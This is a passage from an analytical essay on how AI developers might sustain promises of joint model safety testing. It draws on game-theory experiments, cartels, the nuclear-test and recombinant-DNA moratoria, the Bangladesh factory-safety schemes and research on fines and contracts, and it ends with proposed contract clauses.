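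Other experiments also found that talking increases cooperation. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 results and found an average effect of about one standard deviation, which means the typical player who could talk was more cooperative than roughly five in six of those who could not. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for discussion in person and only 0.46 for written messages, which suggests that developers' testers should meet in person and not leave everything to lawyers exchanging drafts. Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in *Institutions and Cooperation*, drew on six decades of research with 229,528 participants. Of the nine features of the games they examined, communication and a system of rewards or punishments raised cooperation most. People also cooperated less when their interests conflicted more, and a developer's interests conflict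 most with its partner's just before a launch.

### Why people keep their word

A player in Ostrom's games might keep an agreement to avoid a scolding, or to stop the whole group from giving up on it. To isolate the effect of the promise itself, Charness and Dufwenberg (*Promises and Partnership*, 2006) used a game that people played only once, with a partner they could not identify. They ran 15 sessions at the University of California, Santa Barbara, each with 24 to 36 participants, who earned $16 on average.

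Player A could end the game at once, leaving both players with $5 in the main version, or trust player B. B could then keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or play fair, which gave B $10 and A a five in six chance of $12. A could therefore end up with nothing even if B played fair, and was never told what B had done. B was in much the same position as a developer that can quietly give its partner a weak test, though B stood to gain only $4 by not playing fair.

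Without notes, 44% of the Bs played fair. When B could first send A a written note, 67% did. In a version that paid each player $7 if A ended the game, allowing these notes raised the share from 25% to 49%. Across both versions, 79% of the Bs who promised to play fair did so, compared with 33% of those who could have promised but didn't. Part of that gap probably exists because honest people are more willing to promise, but this cannot explain why fair play became more common overall once notes were allowed. Notes from A to B had no such effect, so asking B to play fair worked less well than getting B's promise.

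Charness and Dufwenberg explain their results by guilt. People dislike letting others down, and a promise raises what the other person expects. If A is sure of fair play, A expects $10 on average (five sixths of $12). If B thinks A puts the chance of fair play at t, cheating leaves A $10t worse off than A expected. Let g stand for how sensitive B is to guilt. B plays fair when

14 − 10gt < 10,

which means that gt has to be more than 0.4. Someone with g = 0.6 would cheat a partner who seemed to expect fair play half the time (gt = 0.3), but not one who seemed 80% confident of it (gt = 0.48). If this is right, a developer will feel less bound towards a partner that already expects the worst.

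A rival explanation is that people want to keep their word whatever the other person expects. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the two explanations with 192 students in Jena, Germany, who played eight rounds with a new partner each time. Two students exchanged messages, and the computer then picked one of them to choose between keeping €14 and playing fair on the same terms as before. Before choosing, half of the deciders got a different partner, whose earlier messages they could read. The new partners did not know about the switch, so they expected as much as partners who had not been switched.

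Deciders who had promised to play fair did so 73% of the time when paired with the person they had promised. When paired with a new partner who had received the same promise from someone else, they played fair 54% of the time, about as often as deciders who had promised nothing. Their guesses about what the partner expected were similar, so people apparently felt bound by their own word, and only towards the person they had given it to. This fits Margaret Gilbert's view that partners in a joint activity owe each other something that outsiders do not. So if an engineer who received a promise about joint testing moves to another company, the person who made it may feel less obliged to the replacement.

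Fear of being seen does not seem to explain these results either. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a repeat of the Santa Barbara experiment under double-blind conditions, designed so that participants would not worry about what the experimenters thought. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals. Many people kept promises that nobody could hold them to, which is good evidence against the strict version of the sceptics' view.

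Still, more than a quarter of Vanberg's students broke a promise to gain €4, and even that counted only if the computer later picked the round for payment. The worked example gives an idea of what such a sense of obligation could do for a developer. Suppose that breaking its word costs the developer c in discomfort, on top of any later penalty. With d again as the weight on the next round and q as the chance of being caught, staying pays when

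d ≥ (6 − c)/(6 − c + 10q).

If c is 2 and partners catch one breach in five, the lowest d at which staying is worthwhile falls from 0.75 to 0.67. Before a big launch, when cheating gains the developer 30 instead of 6, the same discomfort lowers that threshold only from 0.94 to 0.93. A fixed dislike of breaking promises therefore helps in ordinary rounds but hardly at all when the stakes are high. People may feel worse about breaking bigger promises, but researchers can't afford to test this in the laboratory with sums the size of a product launch.

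### Groups keep promises less well than individuals

The main reason to be careful in applying these experiments is that companies are not individuals. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 130 comparisons between individuals dealing with each other and groups dealing with each other, when both sides had reasons to cooperate and to compete. Groups were generally more competitive. The researchers attribute this to groups being keener to exploit the other side and more afraid of being exploited.

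The difference was larger when the members of a group decided together, when people could communicate freely, and when the conflict of interest was severe. A company deciding whether to finish a joint test before a launch meets all three conditions. More encouragingly, the difference was smaller when the experimenters had the opponent respond in kind than when the opponent always cooperated or chose freely. A developer may therefore get better behaviour from its partner by making clear that it will respond in kind than by always cooperating.

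Nielsen, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Teams Promise But Do Not Deliver*, had individuals and teams of two play a trust game much like the one in Santa Barbara. Teams promised to cooperate as often as individuals did, but consistently broke their promises. When teammates could not talk to each other, teams kept their promises more often than individuals. Teammates had apparently been helping each other justify the selfish choice. It's easy to imagine managers at a company doing this too, with one saying the partner would do the same in their place and another saying the shareholders come first.

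Putting one person in charge may not help. Pinter, Insko and colleagues found in *Reduction of Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity* that leaders who had to answer to their group were more competitive than people acting for themselves, and a chief executive has to answer to a board and to investors.

The people in these groups had little shared history and no business to protect. Macaulay's Wisconsin manufacturers were groups too and mostly kept their word, but they expected to do business together for years. Their conduct is therefore better evidence for the value of future dealings than for the force of a promise alone. The experiments give no good reason to expect a company to feel bound by a promise as one of its engineers might.

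### How long price-fixing cartels last

Price-fixing cartels show what happens when rival companies make promises that no court will enforce. The members agree to charge more or sell less, but each can profit by secretly undercutting the others. None can sue a cheat, because the agreement is illegal. The economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow (2006) reviewed the evidence on such cartels in *What Determines Cartel Success?* and found that they lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within a year and others survived for more than a decade.

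Secret cheating was a smaller problem for the cartels than the theory would suggest. New competitors and changes in the market did more damage. When demand fell or one member built a cheaper factory, the members had to renegotiate their shares, and about a quarter of the cartels in the case studies ended in such quarrels. AI developers would have similar quarrels, because a company that has just taken the lead has more to hide from its rivals than it did when it signed the testing agreement, and may want easier terms.

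In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), Levenstein and Suslow studied 81 international cartels that competition authorities had caught. The cartels lasted about eight years on average, and most ended only because the authorities stepped in. The sample leaves out cartels nobody discovered, and probably many that fell apart too soon to attract attention, so eight years is a poor guide to how long a new agreement will last.

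Cartels that had planned how to compensate members when sales shifted were less likely to break up. Those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up, although this may be because cartels in trouble have more cheating to punish. Changes in how much individual members valued the future also affected whether cartels broke up, but general interest rates did not. This partly supports the worked example, in which a developer's own d determines whether it stays.

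The cartel in lysine, an animal feed additive, had a compensation plan of this kind. Five producers fixed prices between 1992 and 1995, and each reported its sales every month to one member, Ajinomoto of Japan. A company that sold more than its share in a year was supposed to buy the difference from one that had sold less. A member therefore gained little by overselling, and the others did not have to start a price war to punish it. The cartel ended because an executive at its American member, Archer Daniels Midland, was secretly recording the meetings for the FBI.

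The European Commission found that makers of organic peroxides, which are used in plastics, ran a cartel from 1971 to 1999. It also found that a Swiss consultancy kept the cartel's agreements in its safe, collected the sales figures and helped to check them. AI developers could openly give a neutral host the same job.

A testing agreement could also copy the lysine producers' year-end accounts. A developer that gave its partner ten days of testing instead of fourteen would owe four extra days in the next round, and neither side would need to accuse the other of bad faith. But cartel members had a stronger reason to stay, because membership raised their profits every month. Joint testing gives a developer some useful findings, but may also delay its launch. Cartel members also had a fair chance of noticing cheating because they lost customers. A developer doesn't lose customers when a rival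 tests its model half-heartedly, so it lacks that warning.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

The stakes were higher still in 1958, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing an agreement. That August, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. The suspension would start on 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were due to open in Geneva. Britain made a similar offer. All three governments hurried through a last series of tests before they stopped.

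The Soviet Union tested two more bombs on 1 and 3 November, after the talks had begun. Eisenhower said on 7 November that this released the United States from its offer, but that it would hold off testing for the time being. The Soviet tests then stopped. He probably saved the moratorium by forgiving this breach, since a strict rule of answering every test with another would have ended it in its first week.

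The three governments extended their pledges in 1959. On 29 December, with the talks stuck on how to inspect underground tests, Eisenhower announced that the United States would consider itself free to resume testing from the new year, but would give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, replied that his country would not test unless the Western powers did. The United States was no longer bound by a promise not to test, yet neither side tested for another 20 months. Neither wanted to be blamed for testing first at a time when people around the world feared radioactive fallout. This is probably the best evidence from the episode that public disapproval can restrain a government.

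During the moratorium, starting in January 1960, American scientists carried out about 35 secret experiments at Los Alamos in which a small amount of nuclear material began to react, releasing less energy than a pound of TNT. Eisenhower's advisers had decided that these did not count as weapons tests. Google argued similarly in 2025 that an "experimental" release of Gemini did not yet need a safety report.

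France had never joined the testing moratorium. It exploded its first nuclear bomb in the Algerian desert on 13 February 1960 and three more by April 1961. The Soviet government complained that a member of the Western alliance was testing while its allies claimed to be refraining, and warned that it might not remain bound by the moratorium. The French tests were a convenient excuse for the Soviets, and may have been a real grievance too.

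In July 1961, as the Berlin crisis worsened, Khrushchev told his leading weapons scientists that testing would resume. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, passed him a note arguing that new tests would mainly benefit the Americans. Khrushchev rebuked him in front of his colleagues. The Soviets prepared in secret while their diplomats kept negotiating in Geneva. The government announced its decision at the end of August and tested on 1 September, nearly 34 months after its last explosion. It set off more than 50 bombs in about two months.

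The Soviet Union suffered little for resuming nuclear tests in 1961. Leaders of the non-aligned countries, who were meeting in Belgrade the day it resumed, did not condemn it. On 27 October the United Nations General Assembly voted 87 to 11 to ask it not to explode a 50-megaton bomb, but it exploded the bomb three days later. The United States resumed underground tests on 15 September, but was not ready to begin a large series in the atmosphere until the following April. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that his country would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's explosions from a distance, but did not ban underground tests. None of the treaty's three original parties has tested in the banned places since.

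The moratorium supports parts of both views. Restraint lasted well over a year after the formal American promise ended, which is hard to explain if only penalties matter. But when one government decided that it needed new weapons, its promise, a respected scientist's objection and world opinion together did not delay it. The government also gave only two days' notice that it was withdrawing, after weeks of secret preparation, so its partners had already lost time when they found out.

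### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists have kept to a moratorium on some of their own experiments. By 1974 they had learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria (recombinant DNA), and some feared accidentally creating a dangerous microbe. That July, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria.

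The letter had no legal force. Some signers were giving up their own experiments, and after a colleague objected, Berg had already shelved a plan to put DNA from a tumour virus into bacteria. Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium in the seven months between the letter and February 1975, when about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of it with safety precautions that depended on how risky an experiment seemed.

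The pause may have held only in laboratories whose work others could read about, because the Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme in those years to use genetic engineering for weapons. Still, it held in those laboratories in several countries, among scientists who were competing for major discoveries.

| | Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Nearly three years, with no agreed end | Seven months, with a meeting planned to review it |
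| Parties | Three governments, with a fourth testing outside | Perhaps a few dozen laboratories able to do the work |
| Cost of waiting | A possible military disadvantage | A delayed paper or a lost race for a discovery |
| Who could penalise a breach | Nobody, beyond resuming their own tests | Funders, journals, employers and colleagues |

The number of parties does not explain the difference, since the larger group kept its promise better. The short duration helped a good deal, because a biologist who waited lost only a few months and knew that a meeting would soon review the rules. The nuclear powers might well be remembered as keeping their promise too if their moratorium had been due to end in the spring of 1959.

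Control over money and publication probably mattered too. A biologist who ignored the letter would have needed a grant for the work and a journal to publish it, and colleagues influenced both. Britain's Medical Research Council told the scientists it funded to observe the pause. Stanley Cohen's laboratory at Stanford supplied a ring of bacterial DNA that others needed for such work, and he asked recipients to agree not to use it for the riskier experiments. Sakharov's colleagues had no comparable influence over their government, because it paid for its own bombs.

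Cooperation became harder once there was money to be made. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued binding rules for its grant holders. Early the next year, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing others to copy the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material, but told the public nothing until the journal *Science* reported the episode that September. Congress held hearings, but the team's careers do not seem to have suffered. By contrast, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal grants and stepped down as head of his division after trying an unapproved gene treatment on two patients abroad in 1980. The profession did constrain its members, but even official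 rules did not stop everyone when the potential rewards were large enough.

### What a joint AI test has and lacks

A single round of joint testing on models already on sale meets most of the conditions that helped the biologists. It lasts weeks and has a clear end, and a developer gives up little by finishing it. The testers can talk in person, as the players in Ostrom's most successful groups did, and they belong to a profession that cares about the subject. When only two companies take part, each also knows immediately who is responsible if it doesn't get access. OpenAI and Anthropic completed an exercise of this kind in 2025.

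A standing promise to test every unreleased model looks more like the nuclear moratorium. It has no end date, and sooner or later a round of testing will fall just before a release that a company believes it cannot delay. The parties can help the agreement survive this without involving a court. They can promise a fixed number of rounds and then renew the agreement, forgive a first lapse as Eisenhower did, and settle shortfalls in testing time through a running account like the lysine producers'.

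Developers outside the agreement could threaten it, as France threatened the pause in nuclear testing, though the danger is smaller here. A government that stopped nuclear tests gave up something its rivals could continue, whereas a developer in a joint test can keep training its next model and risks only a short delay. The danger would be greater if members promised to delay a release until their partners were satisfied, because an outsider could then launch first.

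The hardest condition for AI developers to meet is that someone else controls something they need. The biologists depended on public grants and on journals their peers ran. A leading AI company pays for its own research and can publish on its own blog. Its researchers have some influence, but the company can launch a model without them. The other members can withhold only their own testing, and a developer that quits before a big launch has already decided to do without it.

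## Whether binding terms do better and whether they weaken goodwill

People who want signed terms expect that a penalty for quitting would improve follow-through. Others doubt it, and some think a penalty could do harm if a company that used to finish tests because it had promised to starts basing that decision on the penalty instead.

The closest test of binding terms comes from the clothing industry in Bangladesh. Two groups of companies set up factory-safety schemes there within two months of each other, and only one group agreed to let trade unions take its members to arbitration.

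### The Accord and the Alliance

On 23 April 2013, large cracks appeared in Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka. A bank and shops on the lower floors closed the next day, but several thousand garment workers went in, and the building collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people. Donaghey and Reinecke noted in *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* (2017), a study based on 69 interviews, that auditors had checked two of the building's factories against a voluntary industry standard shortly before the collapse.

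In May 2013, clothing brands and unions signed the legally binding *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh*. Some American companies, led by Gap and Walmart, did not want such an agreement and launched the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety in July. Members of both schemes bought from the factories but did not own them, so their role was to make suppliers accept inspections and carry out repairs, even when this delayed an order or raised its price.

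| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Three company and three union representatives, with a chair from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency | Four company representatives, three outside experts, an independent chair and, until July 2015, the head of the factory owners' association |
| Highest yearly fee | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Suppliers that refused repairs | Members had to warn them, then stop buying | Each member chose its own approach to factories "at risk" |
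| Paying for repairs | Members had to negotiate terms that made repairs affordable | Members could offer loans if they wished |
| Orders | Members had to keep up their orders for two years if commercially viable | No commitment |
| Leaving early | No exit clause in a five-year agreement | Allowed, usually for a fee and with public notice |
| Acting on a breach | Unions or companies could go to the committee, then to binding arbitration | Only through the Alliance's bylaws; members waived all claims against each other |

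The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety's *Members Agreement* required a company that resigned within two years to pay the rest of its fees for all five years. The largest members paid $2 million in their first year, so one that resigned during that year would have owed another $3 million. After two years, the charge for resigning fell to one year's fee. A company that stopped buying from Bangladesh could leave without the charge or a public notice, though it still owed its first two years' fees.

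On paper, then, the voluntary Alliance dealt with open withdrawal more explicitly than the binding Accord did, but it was much weaker against members who stayed and quietly failed to do their part. An Alliance member could pay its fees and go easy on a dangerous supplier, and no worker, union or fellow member could bring a claim. Under the Accord, unions representing the people at risk could bring one. That right is unusual in a contract, and it addresses one of the main worries about joint testing, that two developers will excuse each other's failures at the public's expense.

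### Results in the factories

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Member companies | 40 at first, 220 by July 2015 | 29 |
| Factories covered, October 2016 | 1,646 | 770, about half of them also in the Accord |
| Factories inspected | 1,454 | 662 |
| Factories cut off by September 2016 | 41 | 97 |
| Repairs completed | 84% (April 2018) | 93% (late 2018) |

The Accord's membership figures come from the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, and its repair rate comes from the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Five years after Rana Plaza, the need for the Bangladesh Accord persists*. The Financial Express' *93pc remediation of Alliance units done* (2018) gives the repair rate from the Alliance's final report and adds that factories had completed 90% of the repairs most critical to life safety. The remaining figures come from Donaghey and Reinecke.

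Judged by these numbers, the company-run Alliance did at least as well. By September 2016, it had also suspended more than a tenth of its suppliers, compared with about one in 40 for the Accord. The total reached 178 by the end, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018). But the Alliance's repair rate may overstate its performance, because dropping slow factories raises the average of those that remain. The rate also dates from about seven months after the Accord's.

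Binding deadlines did not ensure punctual repairs either. In a 2017 thesis, Hepburn found that about half of the structural problems the Accord's inspectors had identified had not been fixed, many of them more than two years past their deadlines. Factories had done much better on wiring and fire safety, where problems are usually cheaper to fix than a weak column.

The Accord's clause on repair costs was weak because it required brands to negotiate terms that made repairs financially feasible but let them choose how. In interviews described by researchers on an LSE blog, factory managers complained about having to make costly improvements without help, and none reported receiving a loan or other support. NYU Stern's *Bangladesh Factory Safety* (2017) repeats its earlier finding that neither scheme firmly obliged brands to pay for the repairs their inspectors demanded. A brand could agree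 a price with a supplier and call it sufficient, and that claim would be hard to disprove. AI developers would have the same difficulty showing that a promise to give each other "adequate" access had been broken.

The voluntary Alliance served workers better than the binding Accord in one respect. When a factory closed for safety reasons, the Alliance paid its workers up to two months' wages from a central fund, often within days. The Accord entitled workers to four or six months' pay, but expected them to get it from the factory owner with their union's help. When Donaghey and Reinecke wrote, workers at one of eight closed factories had received everything they were owed, workers at three had received part of it, and workers at four were still waiting. Some unions that had signed the Accord preferred the Alliance's speed.

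The Accord's collective penalty was powerful but blunt. If a factory punished workers for raising safety concerns, every member had to stop buying from it, whereas the Alliance left that choice to each brand. One Dhaka factory forced out nine workers, then reinstated them with back pay after the Accord ordered it to. Another, BEO Apparel, sacked 48 workers and refused to reinstate them. The owner closed the factory, which had employed about 1,000 people, after a violent confrontation there.

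### The unions take two brands to arbitration

In 2016, two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, used the Accord's arbitration clause for the first time. They filed cases against two large fashion brands, one in July and one in October. They alleged that the brands had not made their suppliers finish repairs on time or negotiated terms that made the repairs affordable. Among other things, they asked for hazard pay for workers and for the brands to set aside money for repairs at hundreds of factories. Both brands denied breaking the agreement.

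The clause did not say where the arbitration would take place, which country's law applied or who would choose the presiding arbitrator if the parties could not agree (Levine and Ambast, 2020, *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations*). The parties themselves settled the location and who would choose the arbitrator, but they never agreed on the law. The unions argued for Dutch law and the brands for Bangladeshi law.

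The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) gives the timetable. The three arbitrators took up the cases in February 2017 and ruled in September that they could hear them. One brand settled in December, about 17 months after the first filing. The other settled in January 2018, two months before the hearing and eight days after the unions filed their reply, according to the unions' lawyers, Covington (2018). Both brands had met their settlement terms by June, and the tribunal closed the cases in July.

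The second brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, more than four times the highest annual fee the Accord could charge. The two settlements covered repairs at more than 200 factories and provided $300,000 for a fund to support workers, according to LALIVE's *The accord on fire and building safety in Bangladesh* (2018). The clause therefore produced money that public pressure had not. But because the cases settled, there was no ruling on whether a brand that negotiates half-heartedly has breached its duty to make repairs affordable.

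The public also did not learn who the brands were. The brands had asked the arbitrators to keep even the existence of the cases secret, arguing that disclosure might irreparably damage their reputations. The arbitrators published basic facts but withheld the names, partly because the Accord kept information about individual brands confidential. The contract therefore protected the brands from the reputational damage a public accusation would have caused. Developers who choose private arbitration should decide beforehand whether a finding of breach will name the company.

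Two cases in five years is very few for an agreement with more than 200 companies. The threat of arbitration may have made the other companies comply, or its cost may have discouraged the unions from bringing more cases. *Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) argues that the Accord's legal force and the unions' role in running it together compelled buyers to change their behaviour. *Questions and Answers on the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety* (Worker Rights Consortium, 2019) makes much the same case against the Alliance, though the Consortium helped create the Accord and is hardly neutral.

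### How far to trust the comparison

The companies chose their own scheme, and those willing to risk arbitration may have already cared more about safety. The Alliance's members were nearly all North American and probably more afraid of lawsuits. The schemes shared several hundred factories, so the same repair could count as a success for both. Both schemes also worked under intense scrutiny after a disaster that had shocked the brands' customers, so a brand that neglected its part had more to fear from journalists than usual.

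The schemes also influenced each other. Donaghey and Reinecke describe a "levelling up", in which campaigners kept comparing the Alliance with the Accord and the Alliance adopted some of the Accord's features. For example, the Alliance added a rule against reprisals nine months after it started, and the two schemes agreed on common inspection standards. If the Alliance did well partly because it had a stricter competitor, comparing their similar repair rates understates what binding terms achieved. A strict testing agreement between two or three AI developers might likewise shame the members of a looser one into doing more.

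### Renewal after 2018

The Alliance closed in December 2018, and its members said they would hire a local company to monitor their factories. The Accord continued under a second agreement, which took effect in June 2018, but some companies that had signed the first did not sign again. Just Style, a trade publication, named Abercrombie & Fitch and Australia's Pacific Brands among them. By March 2019, 192 companies had signed the second agreement, compared with 220 for the first in 2015. The companies that left broke no promise, because the first agreement had expired.

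The next renewal was harder. A new Bangladeshi body, the RMG Sustainability Council, had taken over the inspections in 2020, with factory owners on its board alongside brands and unions. In May 2021, IndustriALL and UNI announced that they would leave the board because companies' commitments would no longer be enforceable, according to UNI Global Union (2021). Some leading brands were reluctant to bind themselves again. After a short extension, brands and unions agreed on a successor, the International Accord, and expanded the programme to Pakistan in 2023.

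Brands had practical reasons to sign. Worker Rights Consortium's *WRC Welcomes Successor Worker Safety Agreement to Bangladesh Accord* notes that many American universities required companies that made clothes with their logos and bought from Bangladesh to be members. Among those companies, only members could use the Council's inspections. Joint testing does not yet offer AI developers similar incentives.

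Unions and brands later widened the scheme again, letting workers in Bangladesh use its complaints system for matters other than health and safety from November 2025 (International Accord, *Statement*, 2025). Earlier that year, however, three labour groups warned members in *Backsliding Toward Disaster?* (Clean Clothes Campaign, Worker Rights Consortium and Maquila Solidarity Network, 2025) that the safety gains were under threat. The groups thought the original design had worked because neither factory owners nor brands could put their short-term interests first. After twelve years of binding agreements, the parties still had not settled who would control the inspectors.

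### When a fine makes people behave worse

Nobody seems to have measured whether the Accord's members felt less responsible for safety once a contract required it. The usual evidence that this can happen comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to wait when parents collected their children late.

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) followed ten day-care centres for 20 weeks. For the first four weeks, they only counted the parents who arrived late. Six centres then began fining parents 10 shekels (about $3) per child for being more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. Over the next few weeks, lateness at the six centres roughly doubled. It did not fall when they dropped the fine after 12 weeks.

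The fine may have turned a teacher's favour into a service that parents could buy without guilt. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that it showed parents what would happen if they came late. Nobody had told them before, and some may have feared something worse than a small charge, such as losing their child's place. Either account can explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, because parents still knew how little it had cost.

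Only six centres introduced the fine, and none tried a large one, so the study does not show that penalties generally backfire. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues revisited the question with online surveys in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*. Their participants only imagined being late, which is weak evidence of what parents do when a real teacher is waiting.

In experiments that more closely resemble joint testing, Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick (1999) asked people to play managers in an industry that had agreed to reduce its emissions. Managers who faced a small fine and a low chance of inspection were less likely to comply than those who faced no penalty, and more likely to see the choice as a business matter rather than an ethical one. A strong penalty improved compliance.

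The worked example of a repeated joint test shows how a weak penalty could do this. Suppose that breaking its word costs a developer 2 in discomfort, and that a fine of F removes this feeling completely. If its partner catches a breach with probability q, the expected fine is qF, so the fine deters more than the discomfort did only when

qF > 2.

For open withdrawal, where q is 1, any fine above 2 is an improvement. For quiet non-performance that the partner catches one time in five, the fine has to exceed 10, which is as much as a whole round of testing is worth to the developer. A fine below the threshold makes cheating more attractive than it was with no fine. In practice, a fine would probably remove only part of the discomfort, which would lower these thresholds.

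### Contracts and trust between partners

Contracts may also affect what partners learn about each other. In *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust* (2002), Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan reported two laboratory experiments in which people made binding agreements, non-binding agreements or none. People whose partners had cooperated under a binding contract tended to attribute the cooperation to the contract, and their trust dropped when the experimenters removed the option of binding contracts. After a non-binding agreement, people were more inclined to attribute cooperation to the partner's character, and their trust held up better.

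For AI developers, these results favour starting with an informal round and adding binding terms later. OpenAI and Anthropic could each be somewhat reassured that the other finished the 2025 tests without a contract. Removing binding terms after several successful rounds would be riskier, since neither company would know how the other behaves without them. But the experiments may not carry over to companies, because the participants were individuals who had just met, while companies have years to observe each other and many contracts in force at once.

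Research on companies is more favourable to binding terms. For *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?* (2002), Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger surveyed managers about computing and information services that their companies bought from suppliers. They found that more detailed contracts were associated with more trust, openness and cooperation. Detailed contracts and cooperative relationships were both associated with greater satisfaction with the supplier. They argue that a contract makes expectations clear and gives the parties a reason to continue, while goodwill helps them through problems that the contract did not foresee.

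A survey like this cannot show that contracts create trust. Companies that get on well may be more willing to draft detailed contracts, and a manager who likes a supplier may rate everything about it highly. Kyle Mayer and Nicholas Argyres (2004) read 11 successive contracts between two companies in the personal computer industry. The contracts became more detailed as the companies learned from misunderstandings. Much of the new detail specified who would do what and was not a reaction to cheating.

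Later reviews are consistent with both effects. Zhi Cao and Fabrice Lumineau (2015) combined 149 studies of relationships between organisations and found that contracts and trust generally reinforced each other. Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polania-Reyes (2012) reviewed 50 experiments on incentives and moral motives. Incentives weakened people's moral motives in many cases and worked together with them in some.

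One reason for the difference is what people take a penalty to mean. Parents in Haifa received a bill for a small, fixed sum, with no suggestion that they still owed it to the teacher to be on time. A detailed supply contract mostly describes the work, and its penalties apply if the work isn't done. The motive behind a penalty matters too. Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach (2003) ran a trust game in which investors could threaten to fine partners who returned too little money. Partners returned the least when an investor threatened a fine, and the most when the investor could have done so but chose not to.

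### Two clauses for a joint test

A testing contract could put the same $5 million at stake in two different ways. The first clause sets a price:

> A party that does not complete its tests by the reporting date shall pay the other party $5 million. Neither party then owes the other anything further for that round.

An executive facing a valuable launch could pay this and tell colleagues, accurately, that the company had honoured its contract. The second clause states what the developer owes:

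> Each party shall complete the tests it has registered and give the host its raw results by the reporting date. A party that misses the date shall explain why in writing within two days, deposit $5 million with the host, and finish the tests. The host shall return the deposit when the tests are complete. Paying the deposit does not end the duty to finish the tests.

Here the developer has a reason to resume testing, because it loses the deposit if it never finishes, and having to explain the delay marks it as a lapse. The clause would still not stop a company that valued its launch at far more than $5 million, but that company's own safety staff could cite it when they object.

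Neither wording covers conduct that the clause leaves out. A tester could satisfy either version, or a bond tied to dates, by running every registered test carelessly. A heavy penalty for lateness might even encourage this, because a team short of time would rush the work to meet the date. The Accord's drafters had a similar problem with repair costs, because brands had a real duty but nobody could say when they had met it. Developers could leave thoroughness to the two research teams, who would review each other's work after every round.

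Developers could also borrow the Accord's most unusual term, which lets an outsider bring a claim. An independent evaluator could sign the contract with them, with access to the logs and the right to start arbitration if both developers skipped the hardest tests. Developers may resist this more than any fine, because they could no longer excuse each other in private.
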